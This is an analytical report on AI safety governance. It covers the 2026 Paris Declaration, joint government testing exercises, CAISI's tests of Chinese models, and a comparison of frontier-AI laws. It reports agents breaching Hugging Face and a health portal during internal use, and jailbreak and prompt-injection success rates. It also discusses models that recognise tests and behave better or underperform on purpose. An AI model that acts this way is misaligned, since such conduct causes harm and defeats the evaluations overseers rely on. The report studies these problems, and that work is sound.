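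### Who signed the Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and experts, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, also known as the Paris Declaration.

Early lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments and ten companies, and noted that the list was still being updated. The next morning, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) named nine of each:

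- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia and Domyn

The additions were Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian list includes Sakana AI, a Japanese company that the Dutch list leaves out, perhaps by mistake. According to the Canadian list, four civil society organisations also signed: Bengio's LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri. The declaration is open to new signatories, but none appears to have joined by early December.

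Of the seven economies that lead the trade in AI-enabling goods, only Japan, the smallest of them in that trade, signed the Paris Call. The United States, China, Taiwan and South Korea did not, although *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't sign either.

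The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which are among the leading sellers of AI models and services, although the American government did not sign. Britain and Japan also signed the San Francisco Declaration, part of the American-led Pax Silica initiative on supply chains, so joining that group evidently does not prevent a country from joining a French one on safety.

### What the declaration commits them to

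The signatories' first commitment is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want common technical standards and tests that keep pace with the models, especially for the risks of cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They also recognise that the Network can help make results comparable across regions. If they carry this out, the result would be close to the shared test method described in the previous section. But they have not defined "frontier model", set a deadline or appointed anyone to write the framework.

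They also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. A standard format could help readers compare models. Suppose one laboratory reports that its model refused 97 percent of dangerous requests, and another reports that its experts found its own model's help with pathogens "limited". Readers couldn't tell from these results which model is safer. The format could require both laboratories to state the exact model version, the number and type of tests, and whether the testers had tried to remove the safeguards.

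The word "non-sensitive" could undo much of the benefit. If a model gives real help with a pathogen, the details must stay secret, but a company could argue that the fact that the model failed is sensitive too. The signatories haven't settled who decides what counts as sensitive. A workable rule would be to publish every verdict and withhold only the dangerous details.

The signatories' strongest promise is "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities and with independent evaluation. This adds little to the law in a country that already has demanding standards, and there is nothing to comply with in a country that has none. The words "or recognized" are more promising because they would let an importing country apply a foreign test to the products it buys. Sierra Leone, for example,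 could recognise a British standard without building its own testing institute.

Developers themselves promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support evaluation by qualified outsiders, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A developer that already invites a few outside testers could probably keep this second promise without changing anything.

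The shutdown clause is more specific. Developers commit to having fail-safe mechanisms that can stop a model's operations, even during training and internal use. Most rules about products would miss these stages, yet they are where the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Australian portal were running. The clause has two gaps:

1. Developers must be able to shut a model down, but the text does not specify when they must do so. A switch is little use if nobody acts on the warning signs, and Axios reported that OpenAI had seen such signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach.
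2. The duty covers only operations within the developer's control. Mistral could shut down a model on its own servers, but not the copies that other people have downloaded.

The declaration deals with open-weight models mostly by acknowledging the problem. Developers accept that removing safeguards is a risk and mention "abliteration", a technique that alters a model's weights or internal activity so that it stops refusing requests. They also want to keep the benefits of open-weight development. They don't promise to test what a model can do after abliteration, which is probably the most useful thing they could do before releasing an open-weight model.

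The signatories call rapid alert systems essential and see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents. They want companies and governments to share timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control over AI and other early signs of serious harm. But they commit only to exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. OpenAI took nearly three months to tell Australia about the breach of its health portal, and the declaration sets no time limit that would rule out another such delay. It also doesn't name an office in each country to receive warnings.

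Governments make fewer firm promises than companies do. They recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders, but do not agree on who should pay. They commit to giving whistleblowers secure and confidential channels to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. This could matter a good deal, because employees may be the first to know that a company has ignored its own safety framework.

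Nobody is responsible for checking whether countries keep these commitments. The Élysée's copy of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy include "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian copy omits the word. Neither version provides for inspections, progress reports or penalties. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, notes that it isn't clear how the commitments will be enforced, or how well they can work without the United States and China.

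### Does it lack teeth?

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, and also notes that it sets no shared risk limits. Neither the French government nor the signatory companies appear to have replied publicly. CeSIA has sought such limits since at least 2025, when it helped lead a call for international "red lines" that no AI system should cross. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), it joined two other organisations in urging governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.

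The criticism is partly fair. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had to choose thresholds and promise not to release a model that exceeded them. The Paris declaration repeats neither duty, although it builds on the Seoul commitments and doesn't cancel them. A company could publish a very poor test result in the standard format and still release the model without breaking any specific promise in the declaration.

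But shared limits would have been harder to agree on. OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen different thresholds for the same danger, and governments have not set common ones since accepting in Seoul that this was partly their job. AI Safety Connect, one of CeSIA's partners in the September statement, signed the Paris Declaration, so even some advocates of strict limits evidently thought it worth supporting. Common tests could also make it easier to agree on limits later, since governments can't sensibly set a limit before they know what the test results mean. This defence of the declaration will be convincing only if the signatories write the framework. Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 gives them an obvious opportunity to present it to the governments that didn't sign.

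### The agreements and the parts of a baseline

The table compares the agreements with the six parts of a working baseline. "None" means the agreement doesn't specify that part, even if some signatories have their own rules.

| Agreement | Scope | Test | Required result | Tester | Publication | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Advanced AI systems | Each developer chooses | None | Developer and outside testers | Company reports and answers to the OECD | None |
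| Summit declarations: Bletchley 2023, Paris 2025, Delhi 2026 | Frontier AI at Bletchley, AI in general later | None | None | None | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Signatories' frontier models | Each company chooses | Each company sets its own thresholds | Company, with outsiders as it sees fit | A safety framework | No development or release if the company can't reduce the risk enough |
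| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | AI that may affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Risk assessment, with testing where appropriate | Consistency with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Each country decides | Countries' reports to the conference of the parties | Remedies under national law |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Non-military AI | None | None | None | Scientific reports and chairs' summaries | None |
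| Paris Declaration, 2026 | Frontier models, undefined | A common framework that signatories have yet to write | National standards, where they exist | Independent evaluators, with qualifications | Non-sensitive findings in a standard format | None, though developers must be able to shut down models they control |

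## What has joint testing by governments achieved?

The signatories of the Paris Declaration expect the Network to help make safety test results comparable across regions. Its members have been working on this since 2024. They have run three joint exercises and agreed on some good laboratory practice, but they have learned more from the exercises about faults in the tests than about the safety of the models.

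### The Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government testing bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The American government launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members adopted its present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the name change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The change also removed the word "safety", as the Trump administration had done in June 2025 when it turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

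According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI wants the Network's technical practices to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and it will keep advocating for US interests. These aims cause little trouble while members discuss technical questions such as error bars, but they would cause more if the Network had to judge whether a particular American or Chinese model was safe enough to export. The Network currently has no power to make such judgments.

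The Network includes several important exporters, but not Taiwan, the UAE or, most importantly for a baseline on how models behave, China.

### Safety in ten languages

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, a pilot in November 2024. They tested the academic knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, its tendency to invent facts, and its performance in several languages.

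The second exercise, in February 2025, had one strand on languages and another on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language strand. Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The full set of about 700 prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Another AI model, the "judge", marked the answers, and so did people at the institutes who knew the languages.

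On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 percent of the time and the other 73.7 percent. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest. Japan's institute found that jailbreak attempts on one model succeeded 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English.

Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. Repeated runs in English and Japanese gave fairly consistent results. The choice of grader made a bigger difference. Human graders and the judge disagreed about more than 5 percent of the answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 percent in Japanese and 15 percent in Telugu.

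In the Japanese results, people found 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable, while the judge found only 41, all of which were among the 81. A laboratory that relied on the judge would have reported that 90 percent of the answers were acceptable, rather than the 80 percent that people found. The judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information.

Human reviewers also disagreed with each other, and some Korean reviewers changed their minds when they marked an answer again. What counts as harm can depend on a country's law. One prompt was a request for help violating the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless under the law the Canadian reviewers were applying.

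### Tests of AI agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on hacking. Seah, Zheng and colleagues published the results in January 2026 in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as posting tweets from a file in which one tweet included a password. The tools were simulated, so no agent could do real damage.

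The two models passed 46 percent and 23 percent of the tasks on average, far below the scores in the earlier language exercise. Not every failure was harmful, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or, in some tasks, by not managing to use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks. A buyer would want separate scores for danger and incompetence.

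Two other models served as judges. Depending on the language, one disagreed with people on 15 to 36 percent of the tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges classed an agent's task of moving money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

In the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on two public sets of puzzles, Cybench and Intercode. They ran each puzzle ten times and then changed one setting at a time. The main results were:

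- **Choice of test.** This mattered most. In one comparison, the stronger model solved about 68 percent of Intercode and 11 percent of Cybench.
- **Randomness.** Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average Intercode score by 39 percent. The other model was much less sensitive.
- **Tools.** Removing a tool had no significant effect overall, because agents usually found a way around its absence.
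- **Repeated attempts.** One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles in some attempts but not in others.
- **Faulty tests.** One puzzle told agents to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py". This mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail.

The result on repeated attempts matters for setting a pass mark because an agent's score depends on how a laboratory counts attempts. If an agent breaks into a system in three of ten attempts, the laboratory can score it 30 percent for its average success rate or 100 percent for succeeding at least once. The second score may better reflect the danger if a criminal can keep trying.

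Singapore and South Korea later ran a smaller joint evaluation, prompted by the finding that AI agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) covers 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee.

### Who ran the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some tests of their own. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any exercise, and the United States did not take part in the third. Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the whole Network.

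Kenya's contribution grew from marking Kiswahili answers in the second exercise to writing ten new fraud tasks for the third, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues point out that the automated judges were least reliable in languages whose speakers had little control over the tools. They acknowledge that they can't tell from the records whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles or had no alternative.

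In much of the joint testing, therefore, one institute ran a model and others marked its answers. This works well for learning about languages, but it reveals little about whether two governments would reach the same verdict independently. To find out, each institute would have to test the same version of a model without seeing the other's results, and then compare scores.

### What the members agree on

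In February 2026 the Network published eight points of consensus, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute). Members agreed that evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before running it
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test
- choose settings that suit the purpose, such as measuring a model's best or typical performance
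- check for faults, for example by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- state how uncertain the results are and make tests realistic
- consider different languages and cultures

This advice is sensible, but it includes no pass mark or list of dangers to test for. The members also left five questions open: what evaluators should prioritise when money is short, what information they should keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, how to test a whole AI system and not only the model inside it, and whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how the ability it measures could lead to harm. The last question matters a good deal to a baseline, because a high score on biology questions is evidence of danger only if someone can explain how those answers would help an attacker.

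Members met again in Seoul in July. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes papers in which three institutes gave their own answers to some of the questions. Canada's institute favours publishing as much as possible while withholding details such as dangerous datasets. France's recommends asking which results would change a decision before testing, then starting with light tests. Singapore's discusses how to test whole systems in realistic conditions.

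The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also completed its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers tests graded by a computer program, often another AI model. The guide recommends that evaluators run each question several times, keep complete logs and compare the program's grades with human grades on a sample of answers. It also recommends that they adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. Otherwise they may find a prompt that happens to suit those questions and overestimate the model's ability.

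The guide leaves out attacks on safeguards, most issues specific to agents, assessments by specialists and "human uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps a person do something. These are some of the tests a safety baseline would need most. For example, a tester would probably need an uplift study to find out whether a model gives a novice real help with a pathogen. Members plan to work on agents next.

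### How two honest laboratories can disagree

The guide recommends that evaluators comparing results always mark answers with the same criteria and graders. They don't always have to use the same prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do.

Suppose two laboratories, North and South, give the same model the same 100 tasks on handling dangerous pathogens. Suppose also that a model fails the baseline if it scores above 60.

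North uses one standard prompt for every model and provides no tools. The model refuses or misunderstands 40 tasks and attempts 60. Human experts judge half of the attempts to be correct, so the score is 30.

South adjusts its prompt until the model attempts 90 tasks. It also lets the model search the web, which raises the share of correct attempts to 60 percent, so the model gets 54 tasks right and 36 wrong. But South's AI judge accepts all the correct answers and a third of the wrong ones, so South reports a score of 54 + 12 = 66.

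| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Standard | Adjusted to the model |
| Tools | None | Web search |
| Tasks attempted | 60 | 90 |
| Correct answers | 30 | 54 |
| Grader | Human experts | AI judge that accepts a third of wrong answers |
| Reported score | 30 | 66 |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

The laboratories' scores differed by 36 points because they tested the model differently, not because either cheated. The better prompt accounts for 15 points of the gap, web search for 9 and the lenient judge for 12. If South had used North's experts, the model would have passed with 54, but the laboratories' scores would still have differed by 24 points.

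North has the better grader, but South's prompt and tools are better for this purpose, because a determined criminal would also rewrite prompts and search the web. The best estimate of the danger therefore combines North's grader with South's prompt and tools, which gives 54, a figure neither laboratory reported. Governments that wanted to share results would have to agree on the questions, the grader, and how hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities.

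They would also need to record how each laboratory ran the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the same model's abilities may differ between hosting companies, for example because one has compressed the model to save money.

### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI also tests Chinese models, as President Trump's AI Action Plan directs. The table shows four of its evaluations and the models it used for comparison.

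| Chinese models | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, Anthropic's Opus 4 | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark, and much easier to misuse |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 and leading American models, including GPT-5 and Opus 4 | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Leading American models | About eight months behind overall |
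| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with UK AISI | The American models most capable at hacking, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from China | Well behind the American models, ahead of GLM-5.2 |

The first evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, covers 19 benchmarks and has the most to do with safety. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In its later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST reports heavy censorship when users wrote in Chinese.

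CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed and that it performed best in mathematics, software engineering and natural science.

The test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is the closest of these to the joint testing that a baseline would require. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American results were six and seven. In another test, on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the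 best American models took full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' maximum abilities, so the scores compare those abilities rather than the products customers get. Kimi K3's overall hacking score was also less certain than the others because it came from a single benchmark.

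The institutes published their findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights, so there was still time to act on them. But Britain and the United States had no agreement with China on what should happen in response.

### Can a rival's test be neutral evidence?

A Chinese company has good reasons to distrust an American government test. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". His department promotes American AI exports, so it benefits when Chinese models get bad results.

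A biased sponsor can still produce accurate measurements, and some outside evidence is available here. DeepSeek itself put V4 about three to six months behind the best models, and other estimates put the American lead over China at roughly seven months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI's figure of eight months is higher than DeepSeek's, but not drastically, and the difference may come from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's admission is especially credible because the company had nothing to gain by exaggerating its lag.

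The selection of tests is harder to trust than the scores, because a tester can report every number honestly and still favour one side by choosing what to measure. CAISI measured how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American models. This is useful to buyers, but a neutral test of political bias would also include misleading narratives that suit the US government.

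Outsiders can check a public benchmark, such as the one based on Chrome, but they can't repeat CAISI's private ones. Keeping the questions secret does stop developers from training on them. A third country could hold the private questions and run them on both American and Chinese models. Singapore would be a plausible choice because it has an experienced testing institute and trades heavily with both countries. Britain's involvement in the Kimi K3 test helps somewhat, but Chinese officials might not see a close American ally as neutral.

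CAISI's independence from the White House is also in doubt. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October 2026, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to NIST, the centre does have a draft guide to measuring uplift open for public comment until February 2027. Still, a foreign government would have reason to ask whether the White House could suppress a bad result for an American model.

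### Models that recognise tests

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves in the test as it would in real use, but some models can tell the difference. In the English part of the third exercise, Seah and colleagues noticed at least two cases in which one model seemed aware of being in a simulation and five in which the other did. One agent created a fake identity and filled in an application for a US Social Security number, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

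That agent may have looked more dangerous than it was, since it might have refused if it had thought the application was real. It is more worrying if a model looks safer than it is, which can happen when it behaves well because it recognises a test, or deliberately does badly in a test of dangerous abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that it has become more common for models to distinguish between tests and real use.

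Suppose a model acts safely in 99 percent of tasks that it recognises as tests, but in only 90 percent of the others. If it recognises 80 percent of the test tasks, its score is

0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 90 = 97.2 percent.

A model that behaves more safely when it recognizes a test could be safe only 90 percent of the time in real use, assuming it didn't mistake real tasks for tests. A second model that is safe 94 percent of the time in both tests and real use would be the better choice. Yet with a pass mark of 95 percent, the first model would pass and the second would fail. Raising the pass mark to 97 percent wouldn't help, because the first model would still pass.

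Testers can look for remarks a model makes about being tested, but it may recognise a test without mentioning it. The Network's guide calls measuring this an open line of research. More realistic tests should be harder to recognise. In the third exercise, a simulated version of the software platform GitHub didn't accept some common search commands, which could have shown the model that it was being tested.

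A developer that sells access to its model over the internet can also compare test results with how the model behaves for real customers, if it keeps suitable records. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the test results. The developer of an open-weight model usually can't make this comparison.

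## How much do national AI safety rules already overlap?

The Network's tests are not binding, so a company may still sell a model that does badly in one. Developers of frontier models do have legal duties under the EU's AI Act and laws in China, South Korea and several American states. These laws have a good deal in common on paper. Most require developers to assess risks, and several require them to report serious incidents. But only China sets a score that a model must reach before release, and its test mostly concerns what a chatbot may say.

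### The laws in late 2026

The EU has the most demanding rules on dangerous capabilities. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 details how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

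The EU has delayed a different part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job candidates. An amendment moved their start date from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. An AI assistant that recommends drug doses would probably be in the second group. The developer of its underlying model already has duties, but the company that sells the assistant may have none under the high-risk rules until 2028.

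California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, the idea is that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management, collects evidence about how well it works, and can write better rules later.

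New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July with a law that also requires yearly independent audits (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). The law's supporters want the states to build a national framework themselves (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

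China requires filings and security assessments for generative AI that can influence public opinion, and these use a test from a national standard. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. China's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework is closer to Western concerns. The World Internet Conference lists it among China's responses to the risk of losing control of the technology.

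South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meets further conditions on how advanced and how risky it is. The science ministry said at the time that no existing model met all the conditions. It also promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

### Attempts to replace the state laws

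The American state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made some federal broadband money conditional on states avoiding laws the administration considers onerous, according to The Next Web (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Several agencies had until 11 March to do their part, but Jung (2026) reports that only the Justice Department met the deadline. Jung expects overriding the state laws to require a bipartisan compromise in Congress.

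Congress has produced at least two drafts. A bipartisan House draft from June would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither appears to have become law by early December.

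The two drafts would affect a common baseline very differently. SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop a release, so the Senate version could replace it with something stronger. The House version would keep roughly the same kind of duty but make it federal. It is also possible that little will replace the state laws, since leading AI executives met Trump in September to endorse a federal approach based on self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

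Meanwhile, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop further AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). All of California's rules could still disappear, because SB 53 expressly gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it.

### The laws compared by duty

The table covers large developers of the most capable models. The EU column combines the AI Act with the Code of Practice, so some of its details apply only to companies that signed the Code.

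| Duty | EU | California | New York, from 2027 | China | South Korea | True match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Yes, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Yes, under the developer's own framework | As in California | Yes, mainly for illegal or harmful content | Yes, throughout the model's life | California and New York |
| Testing before release | Yes, including attacks on safeguards | Developer chooses the tests and publishes a summary | As in California | Set question tests with pass marks | No set test | California and New York |
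| Outside evaluation | Yes, with exceptions | Developer discloses how far it used outsiders | As in California | Regulators review the filing | Voluntary | California and New York |
| Incident reporting | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 to 4 hours for major cybersecurity incidents | Must monitor and respond, no fixed deadline | Only the 24-hour rule |
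| Protection of model weights | Cybersecurity duty until the weights are public | Developer publishes and follows its own practices for unreleased weights | As in California | General cybersecurity law | No specific duty | California and New York |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for people who report breaches of the Act | Yes, mainly for staff who handle serious risks | None in the Act | None specific to AI developers | None in the Act | No |
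| Largest penalty | 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | 30 million won, about $20,000 | No |

California's and New York's laws match closely because New York copied much of California's wording. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amends New York's law, defines a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident in almost exactly the same words as California's law. The two laws still differ slightly. A California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. New York's regulator can also add reporting requirements, so the two states' rules may become less similar over time.

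In other areas, rules with similar wording often impose different duties. All five jurisdictions require some kind of risk assessment, but the risks assessed can differ. If a Chinese assessor tests whether a chatbot insults national leaders and a European one tests whether it helps with nerve gas, neither will learn much from the other's results. The rules also cover different models. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

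Rules on outside evaluation also look more alike than they are. The Code of Practice requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. In California, a developer must publish its approach to using outside evaluators and how far they were involved with each model. A developer whose framework made little use of them could report no involvement and still comply. The first version of New York's law went further, but legislators dropped its third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

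California kept whistleblower protections in SB 53 but narrowed them with late amendments, and critics quoted in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) object to the limits on who qualifies. SB 53's own protections apply to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains the model and notices something alarming may not qualify. "Illusion" slightly overstates the problem, since California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of SB 53. However, that law wouldn't necessarily protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law.

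Even if the duties were identical, the penalties for breaching them would differ greatly. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine is $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. California and New York also require smaller companies that train frontier models to report incidents, but their penalty clauses cover only large developers.

The two American states' laws also cover internal use, the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Large developers must send officials a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from such use, normally every three months.

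### One incident under three laws

Suppose a large Californian developer has signed the EU's Code and sells its model in New York and Europe. In 2027 it discovers that thieves have copied the model's weights. Ten days later it learns that a buyer used the stolen copy to make a toxin that killed someone in Nairobi, and the link between the theft and the death is clear.

| What the company learns | EU | California | New York |
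|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 9 a.m.: thieves have copied the weights | Report by 6 March | No report yet | No report yet |
| 11 March, 9 a.m.: the stolen copy contributed to a death | Report the death by 21 March | Report by 26 March | Report by 9 a.m. on 14 March |

European authorities hear about the theft at least 20 days before the company has to tell California anything. Under both the California and New York laws, the theft of weights is a critical safety incident only once it results in death or bodily injury, when a warning is much less useful. Once someone has died, New York has the shortest deadline. It runs from when the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the company can't delay reporting by prolonging its investigation. If the company discovers that more people are in imminent danger, both states give it 24 hours to tell an appropriate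 authority.

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. Its whistleblower section includes thefts of model weights that cause only property damage, while its reporting rules do not. An employee responsible for managing the risk of such a theft could therefore qualify for protection even if the company had nothing to report.

The company would have to file three reports on the same facts. California can reduce some of this duplication, because its emergency services office may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. New York may do the same but still requires a copy of the report. This is a small case of mutual recognition, and neither state extends it to foreign laws. A report to the EU would therefore not satisfy California's requirement, even though it was filed earlier and covered more.

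No clause in the three laws specifically requires the company to tell Kenya. New York's regulator may pass incident reports to "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign government. California limits the recipients to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. Many governments also lack a good system of their own for reporting incidents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

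### Models sold only abroad

A domestic law could serve as an export rule if it covered everything a country's developers sell, wherever the customer is. Suppose a developer in each jurisdiction sells access to a frontier model only to hospitals in Kenya.

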